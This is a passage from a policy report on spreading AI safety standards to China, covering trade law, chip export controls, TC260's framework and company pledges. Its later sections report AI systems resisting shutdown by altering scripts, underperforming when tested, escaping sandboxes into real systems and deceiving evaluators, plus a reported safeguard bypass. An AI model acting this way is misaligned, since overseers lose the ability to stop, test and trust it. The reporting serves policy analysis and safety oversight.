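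No one seems to have counted the outcomes of all Chinese proposals. The closest attempt is Exovera's *A New "Great Game"?* (2022), which the US Congress ordered through NIST. Exovera, which belongs to an American defence contractor, counted proposals and leadership posts and found that China has a far larger presence at the ITU than other countries. China's presence at ISO has also grown, but no single country dominates there. Exovera could not trace Chinese influence on finished ISO standards because ISO doesn't publish which countries' experts wrote them.

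These figures measure activity. Exovera reports complaints from standards experts that Chinese delegates submit many poor proposals that solve no real problem, and says the numbers may exaggerate China's influence. It also recommends that Washington make extra funding for standards bodies conditional on the release of data on authorship and on how widely each standard is used. Without such data, nobody can tell whether WAPI's result was typical or unusually bad.

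### What changes when the standard is about safety

None of these contests was about the kind of safety that matters most for AI. A developer's tests for dangerous capabilities mainly protect people other than its customers. WAPI comes closest, since it was meant to protect people's data, but it mainly protected its buyers.

The 3G promise is therefore a better guide than the American success of 2004 to how China might respond to a foreign AI safety standard. In 2004 the United States asked China to drop a rule, and once China did, companies went on selling the equipment they already made, with no need for inspections. An AI safety standard would require Chinese developers to take on new, continuing work, and someone would have to check that they did it. On 3G, China twice agreed to the wording the United States wanted, then assigned the standards itself.

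Regulators later refused to approve Wi-Fi phones without WAPI, although no written rule required it, so manufacturers added it. The requirement changed very little, because phones could include WAPI in their software without anyone turning it on. A safety standard could have just as little effect if it required developers to have a monitoring system but not to act on what the system found.

The 5G compromise is more encouraging, but it depended on two conditions that safety standards mostly lack. The companies could give each code a separate job, and everyone with patents in the resulting standard had a reason to defend it. A patent on a test for biological weapons knowledge would earn little. Negotiators could still divide up the work, for example by letting Chinese experts lead on how companies report incidents while others lead on testing. Chinese experts would then gain prestige and influence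 from the standard, but these are worth less to a company than royalties of $2.50 a phone.

Secrecy may be the hardest problem to solve. In 2003, China in effect asked other countries to trust a cipher they could not examine, and they rejected WAPI partly for that reason. China could make the same complaint about Western AI tests. Testers often keep questions about weapons or cyberattacks secret, because publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train their models on the answers. China could publish WAPI's cipher without weakening it, because a good cipher stays secure when everybody knows how it works, but a test of dangerous capabilities may become useless once the developer has seen it. Beijing would therefore have to trust secret questions written by people in a rival country.

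## Trade law and control over chips as pressure to adopt

American pressure made China drop its Wi-Fi security mandate in 2004, and governments that want China to accept an AI safety standard could try it again. They could argue that China's trade commitments already oblige it to use international standards, or withhold something Chinese developers need, such as chips, until the developers comply. The trade argument is weak for AI. Control over chips is a much stronger form of pressure, but Washington has used it to limit Chinese computing power and has not publicly offered more chips in return for safer models.

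### The duty to use international standards

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty meant to stop governments from using product rules to keep out imports. China joined the WTO in 2001. The treaty's strictest duties concern technical regulations, which are legally binding product rules such as China's mandatory GB standards for goods.

A government that decides it needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly finished. It may depart from the standard if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, for instance because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem. Legitimate aims include national security, health and safety, environmental protection and preventing deception. If a government pursues one of these aims and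 follows the international standard, WTO judges presume that its regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has to prove otherwise.

The duty can decide trade disputes, as it did when Peru won a complaint against the EU in 2002. The EU allowed only one species, found mainly in European waters, to be called "sardines", while an international food standard also allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines" for related species. Peru won because the EU rule contradicted the standard, and the standard would have protected consumers well enough.

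In a 2012 ruling on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, WTO appeal judges decided that a standard is international only if the body behind it is open to all WTO members. The body in that case admitted new countries only by invitation. ISO/IEC 42001 should qualify, but an American laboratory's frontier safety framework and the EU's Code of Practice would not. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade therefore pushes China only towards standards that Chinese delegates could help to write, and so far those demand little of frontier developers.

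Voluntary standards come under a related duty. Du's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* explains that Article 4 requires each member to make its central government standards bodies follow a code of good practice. Under the code, they too must build on international standards, with similar exceptions. China did this when it adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged.

National security is the exception most likely to matter. The treaty's preamble, printed in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, recognises each country's right to protect its essential security. Judges can still ask whether an international standard would have failed to meet a country's security needs. But China and the United States both treat advanced AI as a security matter, and a WTO panel would probably be reluctant to overrule either.

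### Why the treaty hardly reaches AI models

The treaty covers goods but not services. A Chinese robot or a car with driver assistance is a good, while DeepSeek's chatbot and paid access to Alibaba's models are services. Lawyers disagree about whether downloaded software, which could include open weights, counts as a good. A separate WTO treaty covers services, and its duties on technical standards are much looser.

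Trade law could weaken a Chinese safety rule more easily than it could create one, because even for goods, the treaty limits the rules a state makes but does not require it to make any. If China does not require tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons, there is no Chinese rule to compare with an international standard, and no foreign exporter has lost a sale. A foreign company has grounds for complaint only when China demands something different from the standard or stricter than it.

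It is uncertain whether the treaty covers rules for online services, such as China's mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025), the standard took effect on 1 September 2025 and requires internet services to attach both explicit and implicit labels. The treaty requires WTO members to notify one another of planned technical regulations that depart from international standards and could significantly affect trade. China does not appear to have notified this one, although members file thousands of notifications a year and one is easy to miss. China could argue that the treaty does not cover a rule for online services. The EU took a broader view and notified its draft AI Act in 2021.

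Enforcement is also weak. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can often appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. China and the EU have joined a substitute arrangement, but the United States has not. If a country wins and the losing government still doesn't comply, the winner usually gets only permission to raise its own tariffs.

The presumption could still help importing countries. Suppose ISO and IEC agreed on a safety standard for AI in household robots, and the EU required imported robots to meet it. China would find it hard to challenge that requirement as protectionist. The pressure on Chinese manufacturers would come from the EU's control over access to its own market, and the treaty would protect the EU's use of that control.

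### Proposals to make computing power conditional

Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and few companies can design or make them. The American company Nvidia designs the most important ones. Officials can also count and trace chips, which they can't do with model files.

In 2024, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", a plan for the United States and its allies to use their control over chips to support safety rules. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop other countries from undercutting them. Other researchers have suggested that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power for a frontier model and report them to a regulator.

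A licence to supply a Chinese developer with computing power might require outside testers to examine each of the developer's frontier models before release. If the developer refused, the supplier would stop providing computing power. This would work better with rented computing power than with chips sold outright, because a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day, while nobody can recall a chip already installed in Shenzhen. The testers would still need access to the model, and the developer could train another one on computers the testers didn't know about.

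The closest real cases involve countries other than the United States and China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, under an agreement that included assurances to the American and Emirati governments about security and responsible AI. G42 had already said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let approved operators build large data centres in many countries if they met requirements on cybersecurity, physical security and staff.

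The Trump administration never enforced that rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the administration formally rescinded it in November 2026, along with the programme for approved data centres. The rule's security conditions were mostly meant to keep chips and model weights out of Chinese hands. G42's choice shows that companies will accept demanding terms to get American technology, but those terms pushed it away from China. Neither case offered Chinese developers a reward for adopting safety standards.

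### The terms Washington sets for Chinese companies

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful but older chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and they could not reduce the supply available to those customers. Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff.

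None of these conditions concerned AI safety. The laboratory checked the chips, but nobody had to check the models that Chinese companies would train on them, so a buyer that did no safety testing could qualify.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips, although it had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. According to a BIS (2026) announcement, the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls.

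Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts serving Chinese customers on that scale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a foreign company can't avoid the rule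 by training a model itself and supplying it to a Chinese customer.

The licence requirement depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. A Chinese laboratory that tests every model thoroughly faces the same requirement as one that tests nothing, so the rule gives neither a reason to adopt a safety standard.

### Chip sales in late 2026

Beijing has restricted these sales too. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that Nvidia had delivered none, partly because buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. The tariff arrangement sent every chip through American territory, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities.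 ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) adds that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China but didn't explain why. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes no official reason, but reports the view of Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped. Washington had never approved Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for China, as The Straits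 Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes.

Chinese regulators had also discussed making companies show that they were investing in Chinese chips before they could import American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. A Chinese company might therefore accept a foreign safety condition and still be refused an import licence by Beijing.

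### The suspension of two Anthropic models

The US government has also restricted access to AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

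Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes a statement in which the company disagreed that this justified recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

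In this brief episode, access to an American model depended on a safeguard that only Anthropic could change, so a foreign customer could not have regained access by improving its own safety practices. Chinese developers had little to lose, since they train their own models and Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control in 2025. Customers in allied countries lost access without warning, which gives them a reason to keep an alternative ready, possibly a Chinese model with open weights.

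### Whether dependence gives leverage

A simple calculation shows what the dispute over chips is about. Suppose American chips are worth V to a Chinese developer and its best alternative is worth S. Meeting a safety condition costs C, and q is the probability that Washington cuts off the chips anyway. A developer that refuses the condition gets S, and one that accepts gets (1 − q)V + qS − C. Accepting is better when

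(1 − q)(V − S) > C

With V at 10, S at 6 and C at 1.5, the developer accepts if q is below about 63%. If better Chinese chips raise S to 8, it accepts only if q is below 25%. Once S reaches 8.5, even a completely reliable supplier can't persuade it. Under a flat ban, the developer gets S whatever it does, so it has no reason to incur C.

There is good evidence that V is still well above S. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Tencent said that with less access, a future model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale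 back its data centre plans. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax are the most exposed, because they may have to rent capacity from their larger Chinese rivals.

Chinese suppliers can't fill the gap quickly. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Huawei can link many weaker chips into a system that rivals one of Nvidia's on some measures, but it costs $8 million and uses up scarce chips.

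The opposing argument is that controls raise S by giving Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made this case for years, and National Herald's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia return offers China a possible opening* describes it as one side of a split within Washington. Huang profits from exports, but some American officials seem to have agreed with him. According to Tom's Hardware, they concluded that selling H200s to China could slow its push for chip independence while newer chips stayed off-limits.

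Nvidia's falling market share is weak evidence for Huang's argument, because a ban reduces that share even if Chinese chips don't improve. Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened, and one analyst puts its share of the AI chip market at 55% in 2025. China's own import restrictions are better evidence for the self-supply argument. Beijing held back chips that its companies wanted while urging them to buy domestic ones, which suggests that it also expected American sales to delay Chinese chipmakers.

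China is probably moving toward making its own chips, as the self-supply argument holds, but more slowly than the argument implies. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, well before the 2022 controls, so it would have pursued independence without them. The controls added urgency, but factories already running at capacity can't produce many more chips when demand rises. How long American leverage lasts will depend heavily on China's access to chipmaking machines. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten controls on sales of those machines to China.

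Washington's unreliability is a bigger weakness. The US banned exports of advanced chips to China, allowed the H200 three years later, and then restricted overseas computing days before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. China's foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). A Chinese developer has good reason to assume a high q, and might reject even a generous offer because it doubts the chips would keep coming. Smuggling also reduces the value of an offer, since a company that can get chips illegally needs a licence less. According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China this way.

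Beijing would probably give up something to stop further controls. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to halt the "spiral" of restrictions. But it can bargain with minerals instead of safety commitments. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers use, and has suspended a ban on exports to the United States only until 27 January 2027. Beijing would give up less by extending that pause than by letting foreigners inspect its laboratories.

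The November rule could in principle support a conditional offer. It already makes data centres identify their large Chinese customers, and BIS could license extra computing power for customers that accept outside testing. American politics makes this unlikely, because senators who want to deny China computing power altogether have little reason to trade it for safety tests. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that at the December hearing the committee's Republican chairman said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut", and that its senior Democrat attacked Nvidia just as fiercely.

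## How foreign safety ideas enter Chinese guidance and company pledges

Foreign ideas about AI safety have reached China, even though the American chip rules give Chinese developers no reason to adopt a safety standard. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, now warns of AI systems that deceive their evaluators and break out of test environments. Chinese companies have promised to test their models before release. The ideas came through research papers, meetings between scientists, and drafting committees, and no foreign government compelled anyone to adopt them. Chinese researchers also added to the ideas, which makes the foreign influence hard to measure.

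### From research papers to official texts

Most AI research is published openly in English, so a scientist in Beijing can read a paper from Berkeley the day it comes out. An idea from that paper will enter an official text only if someone officials trust supports it and a committee is willing to turn it into a clause.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought such supporters together with foreign colleagues since October 2023. The founders were Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both Turing Award winners, along with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. The fifth meeting was held in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), its closing statement warned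 that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year.

Many of the drafters work outside government. TC260 answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, but in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework it thanked research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Some of these people follow foreign safety research closely. At the first meeting of TC260's working group on AI in March 2026, Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

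Safety ideas also travel out of China. The International AI Safety Report 2026 highlighted TC260's framework and the Chinese companies' pledge, according to China Daily. Bengio led the report, the work of more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) summarised it for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai.

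### Three versions of TC260's framework

TC260 has published its framework every September since 2024. It wrote the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. That version divided risks into those within the technology and those that come from using it. Version 2.0 added a third class for wider effects, such as job losses.

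Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that version 1.0 of the framework already warned that AI could help people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 2.0 explained that models inevitably learn some dual-use science in training, and that extremists could get more through systems that let a model search outside documents. It also advised developers to keep sensitive material about such weapons out of their training data.

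TC260's language on loss of control has become steadily less hypothetical. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in 2024 TC260 said it could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. In 2025, according to the same article, TC260 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human control.

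Version 3.0 also treats model misbehaviour as something that has already happened. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities, or refuse instructions. It gives three examples from what TC260 calls industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores, then intruded into real systems. The framework says such behaviour calls into question whether people can still interrupt a model and whether safety tests work.

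A separate section covers cyberattacks that an agent starts on its own during a legitimate task. This matters for the foreign standards discussed earlier because a Chinese standards body now officially accepts that an AI system can behave differently in tests than in normal use, like a car with a defeat device.

TC260 once said almost nothing about open weights but now gives a fairly balanced account of them. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. It warned that criminals could train malicious models from open ones and that flaws in a popular base model would spread to everything built on it. Its only remedy was an assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Version 3.0 criticises both open and closed models. It argues that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards, while users of an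 open model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy.

### What the framework advises developers to do

Version 1.0 gave mostly general advice. Version 2.0 had more than 30 measures, arranged by stage. It recommended that developers check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, keep logs once the system is running, and be able to return to an earlier version of a model if something goes wrong. For extreme situations, it suggested circuit breakers and a single control that could stop the system.

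Much of the new advice in version 3.0 concerns agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, an appendix says that each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person should approve high-risk actions. It also says that an organisation retiring an agent should revoke its credentials and shut down any processes left running. OhmyNews compares this to the way a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

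These are sensible precautions for a business that uses agents, but they do less to address the risk from a laboratory training a dangerous model. Western frontier safety frameworks usually start from a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. TC260 grades risk by the setting where a system is used, how intelligent it is, and how widely it is used. A mediocre medical chatbot with 100 million users could therefore get a higher risk grade than a far more capable model that only its developer's staff can use. Yet the July 2026 incident that most alarmed officials involved OpenAI agents in an internal test, before any public release.

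Testing is the other weak point. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an expert from a CAC-linked research academy describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told CNR that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails still had gaps that urgently needed filling. His centre helped write version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

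The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. TC260 has also moved quickly to turn earlier versions into more formal standards. Within four months of version 1.0's release, it published a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to binding rules much faster than the United States.

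### What Chinese companies promised

Zhipu made the earliest Chinese promise in a foreign-led forum. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to define the levels of severe risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels. Each also promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this.

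Zhipu does not appear to have met that deadline. In November 2025, nine months after the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight developers with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. It listed published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Zhipu (listed as Z.ai). The Seoul commitments had no penalty for missing the deadline, and Zhipu's customers do not seem to have objected.

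There has been one possible change in practice since. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The Seoul commitments might well lead a company to hold back part of a release while testing continues. But companies also stage releases because they are short of computing power or want paying customers to have a model first, so the staged release alone does not show that Zhipu was honouring its promise.

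In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, made a safety pledge through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their safety work, and support research on frontier risks. Much of this resembled the Seoul text from seven months earlier. The main omission was the Seoul promise to name a level of risk and hold back any model that exceeded it.

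Cihon's analysis would predict this omission, since halting development is the most demanding promise a laboratory can make. The omission may also explain why 17 companies signed the alliance's pledge when only one Chinese company initially signed on at Seoul, although an invitation from a domestic industry body probably helped too. There is little sign that the pledge has changed companies' priorities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around China's main AI conference, found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own.

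### A safety association and a laboratory's red lines

The China AI Safety and Development Association borrowed the form of a foreign institution, the government AI safety institute. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and the United States and Japan soon followed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched the association around the Paris summit. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the association presents itself as China's equivalent of those institutes. It is, however, a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

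The association's English and Chinese names suit different audiences. The English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development first and calls the body a research network. Foreigners wanted a safety institute to talk to, and the association gave them one without requiring Beijing to create a new agency. Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-backed international body, to take over this role.

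Shanghai AI Laboratory went further than the association by adopting a method from foreign companies, a safety policy tied to capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In July 2025 the laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The framework sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", beyond which the risk is intolerable.

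The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, for manipulation and deception, and for the ability to copy themselves or do AI research without supervision. None crossed a red line in that first round, though several crossed yellow ones.

Of the cases here, this comes closest to influence in practice. Chinese researchers tested Chinese models for dangers that the companies had little commercial reason to look for, using a structure that Western laboratories developed first. But Shanghai AI Laboratory can't make DeepSeek or Moonshot delay a release. A Western developer that promises to act when its own model crosses a threshold at least controls that model.

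### The two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word in all these documents is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". TC260 officially translates it as "safety" in the title of its framework and as "security" in its own name, as part of "cybersecurity". The same word appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

Carnegie researchers have mostly read the Chinese texts as evidence of converging concerns. In January 2025 Singer argued in an article for Carnegie that the December pledge brought Chinese companies closer to Western ones. He and Sheehan later concluded that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese officials, standards bodies and developers, which makes it more likely to reflect what its drafters believe. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, and China used the United Nations meetings the following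 week to launch a different AI initiative. However, version 2.0's official English translation and calls for cooperation suggest an international purpose.

The China Media Project, a research group that studies the language of the Chinese state, has warned that such resemblances can be misleading. When Chinese officials speak of AI *anquan*, they also mean political security, which includes the Communist Party's hold on power and its control over information. A company that promises *anquan* testing may therefore be promising to check that its chatbot won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

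Official texts support this warning. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks from AI, and HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* shows that he put political security first, ahead of cyberattacks and leaks of secrets. Version 3.0 of the framework describes how attackers might trick a model into bypassing its guardrails and producing illegal information, which in China includes political content that would be lawful elsewhere. It also classes foreign export controls on chips and software as a risk inherent in AI. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0's principles for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides.

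Still, the ambiguity matters much more for some clauses than for others. A model that disables its own shutdown script or deliberately does badly in a test isn't a censorship problem. The risk of mistranslation is greater in the December pledge, because a general promise to test lets the company choose the tests. If a company tried 10,000 prompts, 9,800 on banned political topics and 200 on weapons, it could truthfully say it had kept its word, but a foreign reader of the English translation would misunderstand what it had done.

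Political control and human control can also overlap. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the party's control too. A government that fears losing authority may take that risk seriously without sharing Western views on free speech.

### Whether foreign ideas made the difference

Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on the five red lines in March 2024, six months before TC260 published the first version of its framework, so comparing the two is a rough way to look for influence.

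| Red line agreed in Beijing in March 2024 | Treatment in TC260's framework |
|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval | Version 1.0 warns of self-copying; version 3.0 warns of accelerating self-improvement |
| Seeking power | Version 1.0 warns that AI might seek power |
| Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Version 1.0 mentions the risk; version 2.0 explains it and proposes limits on training data |
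| Carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own | Version 3.0 gives such attacks their own entry |
| Misleading its makers or regulators about its abilities | Version 3.0 warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide abilities |

By its third version, the framework covered all five dangers. This suggests that the dialogues influenced it, but does not prove it. Chinese scientists helped write the red lines, so the list was never entirely foreign. Other researchers had also been discussing all five dangers for years, and TC260's drafters could have learned about them from many other sources.

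Version 3.0 gives better evidence of where its drafters got their facts. Its example of a model altering a shutdown script closely matches an experiment reported in 2025 by Palisade Research, an American non-profit, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to turn it off. Its example of models escaping a test and entering real systems fits OpenAI's July 2026 incident. Qingzhou Radio and Television's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界* (2026) describes a United Nations scientific panel's account of that incident. According to the panel, an agent escaped its restricted environment, broke into another company's system, deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating. The panel published its account a week after version 3.0 came out, so the drafters must have relied on earlier reports.

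In China, Fang (2026) argued in August for regulating agents, citing the OpenAI incident and similar disclosures by Anthropic in *AI 智能体失控风险*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), called for particular vigilance against frontier models that get round sandboxes and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The same concern appeared in the framework two weeks later.

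In this case, foreign influence came more from disclosure than from standards. American companies published embarrassing accounts of their own failures, and Chinese officials read them. Chen, the security minister, drew a different lesson from news about American models, warning that they threatened China's critical infrastructure. He and the standards drafters may both be right, but his conclusion leads to better defences against foreign AI, while theirs leads to better control of Chinese AI.

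China could also have reached these concerns from its own evidence. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves to a new location and start the copy running. The researchers gave the models a lot of help, so the experiment did not show that either could spread across the internet, but Chinese scientists were already testing for this danger. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials would have had to think about escaping models that summer even if American laboratories had said nothing about them.

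The incidents can't explain everything, because TC260 warned of self-copying and power-seeking in September 2024, almost two years before them. No AI system in China had publicly done anything of the kind by then. Foreign research and the dialogues probably account for much of that early wording, including its focus on an AI that gathers resources and seeks power. Without that influence, China might well have written something similar in 2026, after AI agents had attacked companies. Foreign ideas most likely led China to start earlier, as they did with vehicle emissions.

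Loss of control over AI has become a concern at the top of Chinese politics, at least in words. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that has long campaigned on the danger, quotes Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, had earlier ranked the risk "medium-low priority". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* explains that the academy considered severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the underlying technology, and rated loss of control very severe but unlikely in the near term and technologically immature. The summer's incidents weaken both reasons for the low ranking, so by its own method the academy should now rank the risk higher.

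## What Chinese law requires and what developers do

China was early to regulate generative AI, and its rules mostly govern the content chatbots produce for the Chinese public. Developers must check whether their models promote separatism or discriminate by region. No binding rule appears to require them to check whether a model could escape human control, or help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, although TC260's voluntary framework now includes all three risks.

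### How a recommended standard becomes binding

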